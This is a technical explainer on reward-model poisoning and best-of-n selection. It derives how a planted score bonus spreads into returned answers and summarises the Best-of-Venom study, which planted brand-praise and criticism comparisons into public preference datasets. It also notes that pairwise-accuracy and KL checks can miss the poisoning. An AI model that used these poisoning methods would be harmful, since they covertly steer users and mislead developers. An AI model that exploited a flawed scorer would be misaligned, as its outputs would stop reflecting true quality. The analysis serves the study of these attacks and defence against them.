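# How best-of-n selection passes a poisoned reward score into a model's output

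## What best-of-n selection is and how a reward score gets poisoned

Best-of-n selection, or best-of-n reranking, is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. The language model, called the sampler, writes n candidate answers to the same prompt. The system gives each candidate a numerical score and returns the one with the highest score, which is normally the only one the user sees. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons of answers.

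Best-of-n selection depends heavily on the reward model's scores. Someone who tampers with the comparisons used to train the reward model can poison it, so that it overrates answers with a property the attacker chose, called the target trait (praise of a brand, for example). The extra score an answer gets for having this trait is the score bonus. "Best-of-n jailbreaking" is a different technique, in which an attacker resubmits varied versions of a prompt until one gets past a model's safeguards.

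Suppose a user asks what to serve with a summer lunch. The sampler generates four candidate answers, so n is 4. The scores below are made up.

| Candidate | Clean score | Poisoned score |
|---|---|---|
| A: iced tea, with a short recipe | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| B: sparkling water with lemon | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| C: a particular brand of cola, warmly praised | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| D: whatever the guests like | 0.3 | 0.3 |

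On the clean scores, the system returns A, the iced tea answer. If C's score rises by 1.1 and nothing else changes, C has 2.5 to A's 2.1, and the user reads an advertisement for cola. The sampler's weights and the four answers it wrote are the same in both cases. The bonus changes the output only if it is larger than the 0.7 by which C trailed A, so with a bonus of 0.5 the system would still have returned A.

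### How a reward model learns its scores

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, but few can say whether an answer deserves a 2.1 or a 1.7. Developers therefore collect comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label on the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on model answers. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions can change, and this second answer was preferred. The label records only which answer was preferred, not the reason or how close the choice was.

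The usual bridge from such labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 percent. In the lunch example, the iced tea scores 0.4 higher than the sparkling water, which gives about 60 percent, and 1.8 higher than candidate D, which gives about 86 percent.

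To train a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. Each comparison pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the other's, in proportion to one minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. That factor is 0.12 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 0.88 when it trails by 2. Labels that contradict what the model has learned so far therefore have the largest effect, whether they are surprising but true or planted and false.

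The formula uses only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out. Adding 5 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor which answer scores highest, so an attacker gains nothing by raising every score by the same amount. The tampering has to raise the scores of answers with the target trait relative to those of competing answers.

### What the attacker does to the comparisons

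Paying annotators for comparisons is expensive, so many developers use public datasets instead. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this practice. The attacker can add comparisons to a dataset that other people will train on, but can't control how they use it. The attacker wants to add only a small number, because a large batch would be unrealistic and easier to detect. The aim is commercial or political, to get more answers that mention a chosen company or group in a chosen tone. For example, a marketing team might want more praise for its own product or more complaints about a competitor's.

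The basic poisoned pair labels an answer that praises the brand as better than one that annotators had rejected. If the attacker used only these pairs, the reward model might learn to reward any mention of the brand, including complaints. So the attacker also adds pairs that rank praise above criticism of the same brand, and pairs that rank an ordinary rejected answer above the criticism. Together, the pairs teach the reward model to score praise highest, answers that don't mention the brand lower, and criticism lowest. Baumgärtner and colleagues generated the text by prompting PaLM 2, a Google language model, to write replies similar to the ones annotators had preferred, with the brand worked in. The poisoned replies are close to the good ones in wording and meaning, which makes them hard to filter out automatically.

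In relabelling, the attacker swaps the labels on existing pairs without changing the text. This takes a different kind of access, because the attacker must be an annotator or be able to edit the file. Baumgärtner and colleagues cite a 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues, who flipped the labels on selected pairs so that the reward model gave longer responses higher scores.

Flipping labels and adding pairs can both create a score bonus. Suppose a clean dataset holds 100 comparisons between an answer that praises the cola and an equally good answer that does not, and annotators split evenly. Equal scores fit an even split best, so praise gets no bonus. If an attacker flips 25 of the 50 labels that favored the answer without praise, praise wins 75 of the 100 comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry, a 75 percent win rate corresponds to a score difference of log(75/25), or about 1.1, which is the bonus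 in the lunch example. An attacker who can only add pairs needs 100 new ones, all won by praise, to reach 150 wins against 50 and the same bonus.

These numbers are small next to a whole dataset. One of the two datasets that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned has 44,000 training comparisons. By this arithmetic, the attacker's share of the whole dataset matters less than the attacker's share of the comparisons that bear on the trait. If the clean data rarely mention the brand, few clean comparisons counter the poisoned ones. If none do, the best-fitting bonus has no upper limit, and its size depends on when training stops.

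The counting is a simplification, because a real reward model has no separate setting for cola. Liu and colleagues illustrate the score as a weighted sum of features that the underlying language model computes from the prompt and the answer. Under that description, training on the tampered pairs raises the weights on whichever features accompany the praise. The bonus can then differ between answers, and answers that only resemble the target may also receive some of it.

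### Selecting an answer for the user, selecting answers for training

Developers use selection to make training data as well as to choose answers for users. The two uses are easy to confuse because the code is nearly the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints the two programs one after the other. Both draw 16 candidates, score them and pick the highest-scoring one. The first program returns that answer to the user. The second keeps it if the score clears a threshold, collects such answers over many prompts, fine-tunes the sampler on them, and starts again with the updated sampler. This procedure is repeated best-of-n training, which much of the literature calls rejection sampling.

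The damage from a poisoned score depends on what selection is used for. When selection only picks the user's answer, the poison is confined to the reward model, so replacing that model with a clean one removes the poison from the next answer. When selection picks training data, the sampler learns from the overrated answers and may write more of them even without selection. Replacing the reward model afterwards does not undo what the sampler has learned.

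Both uses go back several years. For reranking finished answers with a reward model, Baumgärtner and colleagues cite WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions using web search. For training, they cite Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model family, whose developers sampled and ranked answers to all the prompts before each model update.

Training on selected answers is still common. *C2* (2026) introduces a reward model built from binary preferences. In one test, that model picks the best of 8 responses to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the picks. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which presents a model for physical-world agents, reports drawing 4 reasoning traces per query and keeping a trace only if its final answer passed an automatic check and a language model acting as critic approved the reasoning. The *C2* set-up is much closer to the attack described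 above, because its scorer learned from preference labels and there is no separate check on the answer.

The clearest accounts from large laboratories of selection at the moment of answering concern benchmarks and competitions. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using a learned scoring model and compute equal to 256 independent samples. It adds that the deployed model did not offer this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* describes a similar procedure for repairing software, which samples several attempts in parallel, discards patches that break the visible tests, and uses "an internal scoring model" to choose among the rest. With this procedure, Claude Opus 4 rose from 72.5 to 79.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 72.7 to 80.2. These gains come from the whole procedure,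 so they do not show how much the scoring model contributed.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) separates out the effect of selection. OpenAI's system o1-ioi competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It generated 10,000 programs for each subtask, grouped those that behaved alike, and ranked them using a learned scoring function and their failures on test inputs. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, while 50 random picks would have averaged 156. Selection can also work without a learned scorer. For o3, the successor model, OpenAI submitted the 50 programs out of 1,024 on which the model had spent the most computation, and scored 395.64 points.

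Whether ordinary users receive answers chosen by a scoring model is harder to establish. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking-pro, available in ChatGPT, as gpt-5-thinking in a setting with parallel test-time compute. That setting could use a scorer, but it could also choose an answer by majority vote, which involves no reward model to poison. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations in the parallel setting because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking strong proxies. This is reasonable if selecting among answers doesn't change their character. A poisoned scorer would change it, and tests of the sampler alone would miss the problem.

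Research groups have been more forthcoming in 2026, and their scorers vary a good deal:

- Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, ran up to 16 parallel threads on each programming problem. The same model that wrote the programs judged each one several times, and the system returned the program with the most positive verdicts.
- In *SWE-Master* (2026) a reward model simulates a test report for each attempted repair, three times over, and the system submits the patch from the attempt it selects on those predictions. The predictor was right 77.59 percent of the time.
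- Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, entered NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Up to three finalist proofs per problem each received 48 scores from model judges, and the proof with the highest mean went to the official graders, who awarded 30 of 42 points in all.

An attacker who can alter only human comparisons could do little to most of these systems. Zhang and colleagues trained their judge on programs they had labelled by running them, and the *SWE-Master* predictor was trained on real test results. In either system, selection would still pass a bad score's effect on to the output, as in the lunch example, but the attacker would have to corrupt the scorer some other way.

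### What selection does without

Reinforcement learning also turns reward scores into behaviour, but more slowly. In PPO, which Liu and colleagues describe as one of the most widely adopted algorithms for this purpose, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a gradient step shifts the model's weights towards what scored well. These steps repeat many times, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A poisoned reward changes the model's behaviour only if the model produces the overrated behaviour during training and is rewarded for it often enough for the updates to add up despite the penalty.

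Best-of-n selection takes no gradient step, and the sampler need not discover the rewarded behaviour during training, so it can be a model finished long before the attacker tampered with any comparisons. The first request that uses the poisoned reward model can already return a poisoned answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a framework paper without new model experiments, makes the general point that one best-of-n call can exploit a scorer's mistake without any persistent learning.

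Wahi also notes that best-of-n can only return answers that the sampler wrote, whereas weight updates can make behaviour common that the original model would almost never have produced. A poisoned score can therefore promote a trait only if at least one of the n candidates already has it. If the four lunch suggestions had been iced tea, water, lemonade and a shrug, no candidate would have received the bonus, whether it was 1.1 or 100. The condition is easier to meet when the trait is more common or n is larger. A trait that appears in one answer out of a thousand will nearly always be missing from four candidates, but 10,000 candidates will nearly always include it.

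## How the poisoned share of outputs grows with n

Suppose the score bonus is so large that any candidate with the target trait outscores every candidate without it. The returned answer then lacks the trait only if all n candidates lack it. Each candidate has the trait with probability p, the base rate, and the sampler draws the candidates independently, so all n lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The selected share, meaning the share of returned answers that have the trait, is therefore

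selected share = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Iyengar (2026) calls this quantity "coverage" in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and uses it for the chance that at least one of n attempts at a problem is correct. With a poisoned scorer, the formula gives the chance that the system finds an answer the attacker wants. The table shows some values, calculated for this report.

| Base rate p | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
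|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 27.5% | 47.4% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 18.5% | 56.0% | 80.6% | 96.2% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 59.0% | 97.2% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the sampler praises a brand in one answer out of a hundred, that praise appears in more than a quarter of the answers users see when n is 32. Half the outputs carry the trait when (1 − p)^n equals one half. For small p, this happens near n = 0.69/p, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. That is 69 candidates for a base rate of 1 percent, about 14 for 5 percent, and about 690 for 0.1 percent. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) gives a similar scale for finding correct answers, on the order of 1/Δ candidates, where Δ is the margin by which the correct answer is more probable than the next most likely one.

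### The n-fold limit

While n times p is small, the selected share grows almost in proportion to n, so four candidates nearly quadruple it. It can never grow faster than that, however large the score bonus, because the returned answer has the trait only if at least one candidate has it, and the chance of that is at most n times p.

The limit applies to single answers too. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n selection returns a particular answer, assuming that no two answers have the same score. This probability is F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that a fresh candidate scores no higher than that answer and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. F − G is the probability that the sampler writes that answer in one draw. Since neither F nor G exceeds 1, F^n − G^n is at most n(F −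 G). For the highest-scoring answer, F equals 1, and the expression reduces to the simple formula, 1 − G^n.

For a trait the sampler never produces, the limit is zero. However, Wahi points out that a standard language model gives at least some probability to every sequence of tokens its settings allow. Even so, a trait with a base rate of one in a million reaches at most 0.0064 percent of outputs at n = 64, which for most purposes is the same as not appearing.

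Wahi works through a small example with five possible answers, in which the scorer gives its top mark to a poor answer that the sampler writes only 0.5 percent of the time. As n grows, true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.31 without selection to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the poor answer displaces better ones. By the formula above (own arithmetic), quality peaks at n = 8, when the system returns the poor answer only 4 percent of the time, and that share reaches half at n = 139. Someone who tested this scorer with eight candidates would see a large improvement and could easily miss the fault.

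### When the bonus can lose

A real bonus is finite. In the lunch example, a bonus of 0.5 was too small to put the cola first. To see what a finite bonus does over many prompts, suppose the candidates' clean scores follow some distribution, the trait is independent of the clean score, and the poisoned reward model adds a constant b to the score of every answer with the trait.

Iyengar derives an exact formula for the chance that top-score selection returns a correct answer. Nothing in it depends on correctness, so it works equally well for a planted trait:

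selected share = n × p × average of H(Y)^(n−1)

Here Y is the poisoned score of a random answer that has the trait, and H(Y) is the fraction of all candidates, with or without the trait, that score below it. A candidate wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, so H(Y) is raised to the power n − 1.

Iyengar shows that as n grows without limit, this share approaches the proportion of answers at the very top of the score range that have the trait. That proportion depends on the shape of the upper tail. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) ask whether an extreme score is evidence of quality, and work out the possible cases for a score that is the sum of true quality and an independent error. Their theorem applies to a planted trait if the bonus replaces quality and the clean score replaces the error.

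The table below compares the poisoned share of outputs for three tail shapes, calculated for this report from Iyengar's formula with a base rate of 5 percent and a bonus of two units. The unit is the standard deviation for the normal distribution and the scale parameter for the exponential. In the power-law column, the fraction of clean scores above s is 1/(1 + s)². Because the meaning of a unit differs somewhat between columns, the useful comparison is how each share changes with n.

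| n | Bonus always wins | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 16 | 56% | 38% | 27% | 20% |
| 32 | 81% | 53% | 28% | 15% |
| 64 | 96% | 68% | 28% | 11% |
| 1,024 | nearly 100% | 96% | 28% | 6% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 28% | 5% |

An answer with the trait needs a clean score of only s − 2 to reach a poisoned score of s, while any other answer needs a clean score of s. The advantage is therefore the frequency of clean scores of s − 2 divided by the frequency of clean scores of s.

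With normal scores, that advantage keeps growing as the score rises, because a normal tail thins out faster further from the mean. It is about 7 at s = 2, 55 at s = 3 and 400 at s = 4. Answers without the trait initially outnumber those with it 19 to 1, and the bonus makes up for this at around s = 2.5. More candidates mean a higher winning score, and at higher scores almost every answer has the trait. The share therefore tends to 1 for any positive bonus, though a small bonus needs far more candidates to bring it close to 1.

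An exponential tail thins by the same factor with every unit, so the advantage is e², or about 7.4, at every height. The limiting share is

p·e^b / (p·e^b + 1 − p)

with b measured in scale units, which gives 28 percent here. There is a simple way to see why it stops. Every answer with the trait scores at least 2, and so do 13.5 percent of the others. Above 2, the two groups' scores are distributed in the same way, so the winner is in effect a random pick from the candidates that got past 2. Extra candidates only make it more likely that somebody gets past 2, and by n = 32 that is nearly certain.

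When scores follow a power law, the highest scores are so far apart that adding two units hardly matters. The advantage falls from 8 at s = 3 to 1.8 at s = 10 and 1.06 at s = 100. Among a thousand candidates, the winner usually has a very high clean score and would have won anyway. The selected share therefore rises at first, peaks at about 21 percent near n = 12, and then falls back to the base rate.

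*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that heavy-tailed errors in the reward can leave a model with a high reward and no gain in true usefulness. The same errors also protect against a planted bonus, because the bonus is small compared with the extreme scores of some clean answers. This defence is weak, since the clean answers that win may have little merit beyond their high scores.

Heavier tails take effect at smaller n. Gui and colleagues simulated selection with up to 512 candidates, using errors from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails. The heaviest tails produced the predicted decline. With 30 degrees of freedom, the curve was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually falls. A power-law tail can therefore behave like the tail of a normal distribution at every practical n.

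Researchers commonly assume that reward scores are normally distributed. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models them this way and reports evidence that the assumption is reasonable. If it holds for a poisoned reward model, the normal column applies, and the poisoned share of outputs rises steadily as n increases.

A test with few candidates will not show which column applies, since all three finite-bonus columns show 15 percent at n = 4. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, for scorers meant to pick out correct answers, accuracy at small n barely constrains accuracy at large n. In one of their experiments, on a school-level maths problem, different scorers gave similar results at first and then diverged widely. They derive the limiting accuracy from the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. For a planted trait, that curve would plot the fraction of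 trait answers above a score threshold against the fraction of other answers above it. In the exponential example the slope is 7.4, and their formula gives the same 28 percent.

A better check is to look at the tail directly. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the fraction of low-quality answers that score above each level. For a planted trait, the same plot uses answers without the trait. A straight line means an exponential tail, a line that keeps getting steeper suggests a normal one, and a line that flattens out suggests a power law. However, a pool of a few hundred answers contains almost nothing about the top 0.1 percent, and selection begins to depend heavily on that region once n approaches 1,000.

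Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them, whether by taking logarithms or squeezing them between 0 and 1, leaves the winner unchanged. Whether a poisoned output wins depends on the size of the bonus compared with the gaps between the best clean scores.

### A bonus that varies between answers

The calculation so far gives every answer with the trait the same bonus. With a real reward model, the bonus can vary between answers, which widens the spread of scores among answers with the trait.

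Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show what a wider spread does. If two groups of answers have normal scores, the group with the larger standard deviation eventually supplies nearly all the winners, even when its average is lower. They estimate the crossover at

n ≈ exp(d² / (2(σ₁ − σ₂)²))

where d is the gap between the averages and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. An attack could therefore fail on average and still succeed at large n.

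I would not make too much of this for rare traits. Suppose answers with the trait score one point lower on average than other answers, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. The formula puts the crossover at about 7 candidates, but it leaves out the base rate. With p = 0.05, the two groups split the wins evenly only at tens of thousands of candidates (own arithmetic). At ordinary values of n, the average bonus matters much more than its spread.

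### From pairwise accuracy to first place

Benchmarks usually grade a reward model on pairs of answers and report how often it scores the better one higher. The same method can measure how often a poisoned reward model scores a poisoned answer above a clean one. Best-of-n selection is a harder test, because a poisoned candidate has to outscore every other candidate.

Converting one figure into the other requires an assumption about the scores. Suppose they are normal with equal variance, and that poisoned answers average d standard deviations more than clean ones. Yano and colleagues' formula for the chance of winning a single comparison then becomes

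pairwise accuracy = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An accuracy of 88 percent corresponds to d = 1.66. The chance that one poisoned candidate beats m clean ones is

chance of first place = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^m dx

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral runs over every score x that the poisoned candidate might get, and weights each by the chance that all m rivals fall below it. For d = 1.66 and m = 31 it comes to 0.364 (own arithmetic), or a little over one in three. Without any bonus, the candidate would come first one time in 32, or 3.1 percent of the time.

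The result assumes that exactly one of the 32 candidates is poisoned, that the scores are independent, and that all clean candidates come from one distribution. It also assumes that the 88 percent comes from similar comparisons, between poisoned and clean answers to the same prompt. If the benchmark used easier pairs, such as a fluent poisoned answer against a clumsy clean one, the poisoned candidate's true chance of coming first would be lower.

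The poisoned candidate's 88 percent chance of beating a single rival is far too high an estimate of its chance of beating all 31. Raising 0.88 to the 31st power gives 1.9 percent, which is far too low because it treats the 31 comparisons as independent. They all involve the same poisoned candidate, so if it gets a high score it tends to beat every rival, and if it gets a low score it loses to many at once.

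Without the normal assumption, a pairwise accuracy of 88 percent is compatible with any chance of first place from 1.9 to 88 percent. Let U be the fraction of clean answers that the poisoned candidate outscores. Pairwise accuracy is the average of U, while the chance of first place against 31 clean answers is the average of U^31. The chance is lowest, at 1.9 percent, if U is always 0.88. It is highest, at 88 percent, if the poisoned candidate beats every clean answer 88 percent of the time and loses to every one of them the other 12 percent. A study that reports only pairwise accuracy therefore leaves the effect on selection largely undetermined.

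Under the normal assumption, a candidate with the trait has a 16 percent chance of beating 31 clean candidates when the accuracy is 75 percent, and a 60 percent chance when it is 95 percent. The bonus of two standard deviations in the earlier table corresponds to an accuracy of 92 percent. With that bonus, the selected share at n = 32 was 53 percent, which accounts for prompts where several candidates have the trait and prompts where none does.

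### Overrating and underrating

Overrating one candidate does more damage than underrating one. If one of 32 sensibly scored candidates, chosen at random, receives a huge bonus, its chance of being returned rises from 1 in 32 to near certainty. If it receives a huge penalty instead, the output changes only if that candidate would have come first, which happens one time in 32. Even then, the user gets the runner-up, which trails the winner by only about 0.4 standard deviations on average when scores are normally distributed.

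*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so tends to overpay. Similarly, the highest-scoring candidate is disproportionately likely to have been overrated by the reward model. Poisoning the reward model makes some of these overestimates favor answers the attacker likes.

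The asymmetry applies to single candidates, not to whole classes of answers. Suppose an attacker wants to remove a safety warning that appears in 90 percent of the sampler's answers. If the poisoned score ranks every answer without the warning above every answer with it, the warning survives only when all n candidates include it. At n = 32 that happens 3.4 percent of the time. Penalising the warning has the same effect as overrating the 10 percent of answers that omit it, because only differences between scores matter. Suppressing content can therefore be as effective as promoting it, provided the sampler sometimes omits that content without the attack.

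### Base rates that differ between prompts

So far p has been a single number, but in practice it can vary with the question. A sampler may mention cola often when asked about drinks and never when asked about tax law. Putting the average p into the simple formula then gives too high a figure for the poisoned share of outputs.

Suppose the trait appears in half the answers to questions about drinks, which make up a tenth of all prompts, and in no answers to other prompts. The average base rate is then 5 percent. At n = 32, the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^n predicts that 81 percent of selected answers will have the trait, but the true share is 10 percent (own arithmetic). Selection returns the trait almost every time on drinks questions and never on the other prompts. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so a high base rate on some prompts can't make up for a low one on others.

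Iyengar reports measurements, again for correct answers instead of poisoned ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct solution 96 percent of the time. The figure calculated from each problem's measured solve rate is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

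A low average can hide a high share on some prompts. In the cola example, a tester who sampled prompts at random would find the advertisement in 10 percent of outputs, while users who ask about drinks would get it nearly every time. To apply the formulas correctly, one has to estimate p and calculate the selected share for each prompt before averaging the shares.

### Why KL divergence can miss the change

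Researchers often use KL divergence to measure how far selection moves a system's output distribution from the sampler's. It is the average, over the answers the system returns, of the logarithm of how many times more probable selection made each answer. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n selection has a KL divergence of at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

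The upper bound on the divergence is 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and about 2.5 at n = 32. Beirami and colleagues refute earlier papers that treated this bound as the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. The bound is nearly exact for long answers, which the sampler rarely repeats word for word. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the true value at n = 32 is less than 0.002 nats below the bound (calculated here from their result).

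The bound does not depend on the scores. When the answers are long and varied, a clean reward model and a poisoned one both move the output by about 2.5 nats at n = 32. A developer who tracks only this number will not notice the poisoning.

A trait can also become much more common while the KL divergence stays small. If the bonus always wins, selection from 32 candidates raises a trait from 0.1 percent of answers to 3.2 percent. When answers are distinguished only by whether they have the trait, this more than thirtyfold increase contributes only 0.08 nats to the divergence (own arithmetic). Raising a trait from 1 percent to 27.5 percent contributes 0.69 nats. KL divergence is an average over all returned answers, so a rare trait has little effect on it even when the trait becomes many times more common.

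Wahi uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to turn a KL divergence into a limit on how much extra scoring error selection can introduce. Applied to a trait, the inequality limits the change in its share of outputs to the square root of half the divergence. That limit is 56 percentage points at 0.64 nats and 112 at 2.5 nats, where it has no effect because a share cannot change by more than 100 points.

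A model can give the overrated answer more often even when the divergence is smaller. In another of Wahi's examples, a model gives three answers with equal probability and the scorer overrates one of them. One change to the model produces a divergence of 0.280 nats and cuts the overrated answer from 33 percent of outputs to 15 percent. Another produces a divergence of only 0.013 nats but raises that share to 40 percent.

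## Best-of-Venom: a poisoned reward model ranks 32 candidates

The formulas above take the score bonus as given. Baumgärtner and colleagues created one by adding planted comparisons to two public datasets and training reward models on the result. They then had those models rank 32 candidate answers to each prompt. The study provides limited evidence about selection alone because the team also poisoned the sampler's training data, and most of the headline figures come after rounds of retraining. It also kept n at 32 throughout, so it doesn't measure how the poisoned share changes with n.

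### Twenty-four attacks

The targets were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. On each of the two datasets, the team ran two attacks per name, one to get praise into the model's answers and one to get criticism, for a total of 24 attacks. The target trait is a mention of the name in the tone the attacker wanted.

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) infers preferences from Reddit votes. HH-RLHF consists of conversations between people and an AI assistant, with a choice between two replies, and the team used its helpfulness subset. The table shows how many comparisons of each kind they planted for an attack meant to produce praise. For an attack meant to produce criticism, they swapped praise and criticism.

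| | SHP | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 348,718 | 43,835 |
| Planted: praise beats an ordinary rejected answer | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Planted: praise beats criticism | 750 | 500 |
| Planted: an ordinary rejected answer beats criticism | 750 | 500 |
| Planted comparisons relative to the original ones | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Planted answers relative to the sampler's original training answers | 5.1% | 2.3% |

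The last row is there because the developer in this scenario fine-tunes the sampler before selection starts, using preferred answers from the same dataset, which include the planted ones. SHP has about nine comparisons per prompt but supplies only one answer per prompt for fine-tuning, so the planted answers make up a larger share of the sampler's data than of the reward model's.

The reward model was FLAN-T5 XL, an open Google model with 3 billion parameters, and the sampler was an 11-billion-parameter model from the same family. Both are small compared with the models that companies deploy.

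### What the reward models learned

The next table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, averaged over the six names. The planted answers here are new ones that PaLM 2 wrote for test prompts, using the same method as for the training poison.

| Comparison | HH-RLHF, clean model | HH-RLHF, poisoned model | SHP, clean model | SHP, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferred answer beats rejected answer | 71.8 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
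| Planted praise beats the preferred answer | 30.5 | 95.2 | 62.1 | 91.2 |
| Planted criticism beats the preferred answer | 13.9 | 80.4 | 67.4 | 88.5 |
| Wanted tone beats the opposite tone | 49.7 | 91.9 | 49.3 | 91.7 |

A developer who checks the reward model on ordinary test pairs would not notice the poisoning, because accuracy stays near 72 percent on both datasets. Few of these pairs are likely to mention Pfizer or Shell, so the bonus rarely affects which response scores higher.

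The poisoned reward models scored the planted answer above the one people had originally preferred in 80.4 to 95.2 percent of pairs, depending on dataset and tone. Their training data did not include that comparison, only pairs in which a preferred or planted answer beat a rejected one. The planted answers probably scored higher because no training pair contradicted them, while ordinary preference labels are noisy and the best fit to noisy labels has smaller score differences.

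On SHP, however, part of that lead existed before the attack. The clean SHP model already preferred PaLM 2's criticism to the original Reddit reply in 67.4 percent of pairs. If scores are normal with equal variance, as in the earlier conversion, poisoning raised the score of the planted criticism by about 1.1 standard deviations on SHP and 2.7 on HH-RLHF. It raised the score of the planted praise by about 1.5 and 3.1 (calculated for this report from the averages in the table). The attack therefore moved the HH-RLHF model about twice as far, even though the two poisoned models look equally compromised on the planted pairs.

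The larger share of planted comparisons in HH-RLHF may explain some of this. *PoisonBench* (2024), which tested preference poisoning on 21 language models, found a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share of the data and the attack's effect. But the two datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute the result to the share alone.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also changed the recipe to see what each part contributed. Without the pairs that contrast praise with criticism, the HH-RLHF model ranked planted answers above preferred ones 99.6 percent of the time. It also ranked mentions in the wrong tone above preferred answers more than 99 percent of the time, which those pairs are meant to prevent.

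Training a reward model to favor a name takes fewer examples than training it to favor a particular opinion of that name. Halving the number of planted pairs on HH-RLHF reduced the average preference for planted answers only from 87.8 to 86.2 percent, but it weakened control over tone much more. In the attacks that aimed at criticism, the reward model scored criticism above praise in only 34.7 percent of pairs, down from 88.2.

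The bonus also spread to names the attacker had not chosen. The team replaced the names in the planted answers, for example swapping Coca-Cola for its competitor Pepsi and Shell for BP. On HH-RLHF, the poisoned models preferred the answer praising the substitute to the original reply in 76.2 percent of pairs, compared with 95.2 percent for the intended names.

Length alone does not explain the planted answers' high scores. Adding a brand to a short reply makes it longer, and on HH-RLHF a rule that always picks the longer answer would prefer the planted one 76.8 percent of the time. The clean reward model preferred it only 22.2 percent of the time.

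A smaller, 330-million-parameter reward model was almost as easy to poison with praise on HH-RLHF (93.4 percent) but much less responsive to planted criticism (53.8 percent). *PoisonBench* likewise found that larger models are not inherently more resistant. The *Best-of-Venom* team tested these variants only on pairs of answers, so their effect on selection and retraining is unknown.

### Where the poisoned candidates rank

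If the scores are normally distributed, a pairwise accuracy of 88 percent means that a lone poisoned candidate has a little over a one in three chance of ranking first among 32. Baumgärtner and colleagues provide more direct evidence by showing the rankings. For every prompt where at least one of the 32 candidates had the target trait, they sorted the candidates by poisoned score and marked those with the trait.

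In the successful attacks, the poisoned reward model ranks the marked candidates together at the top, even before any retraining, when often only a few of the 32 have the trait. This matches the lunch example, where the cola answer ranked first among four suggestions.

The display leaves out prompts where no candidate had the trait and the bonus therefore could not affect the selection. This makes the attack look more effective than it would if measured by the share of all users who would see a poisoned answer.

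Some attacks show a much more even spread, closer to what a reward model with no bonus would produce. The team gives two examples, criticism of refugees on HH-RLHF and criticism of Shell on SHP.

The Shell case seems odd because the same poisoned reward model scored planted criticism of Shell above the original reply in 91.6 percent of pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues suspect that the sampler's mentions of Shell differed from the planted text, so the reward model did not detect them. PaLM 2 wrote the answers in the pairwise test, while FLAN-T5 wrote the 32 candidates. A reward model can learn to raise its scores for one model's criticism of Shell but raise them little for another's.

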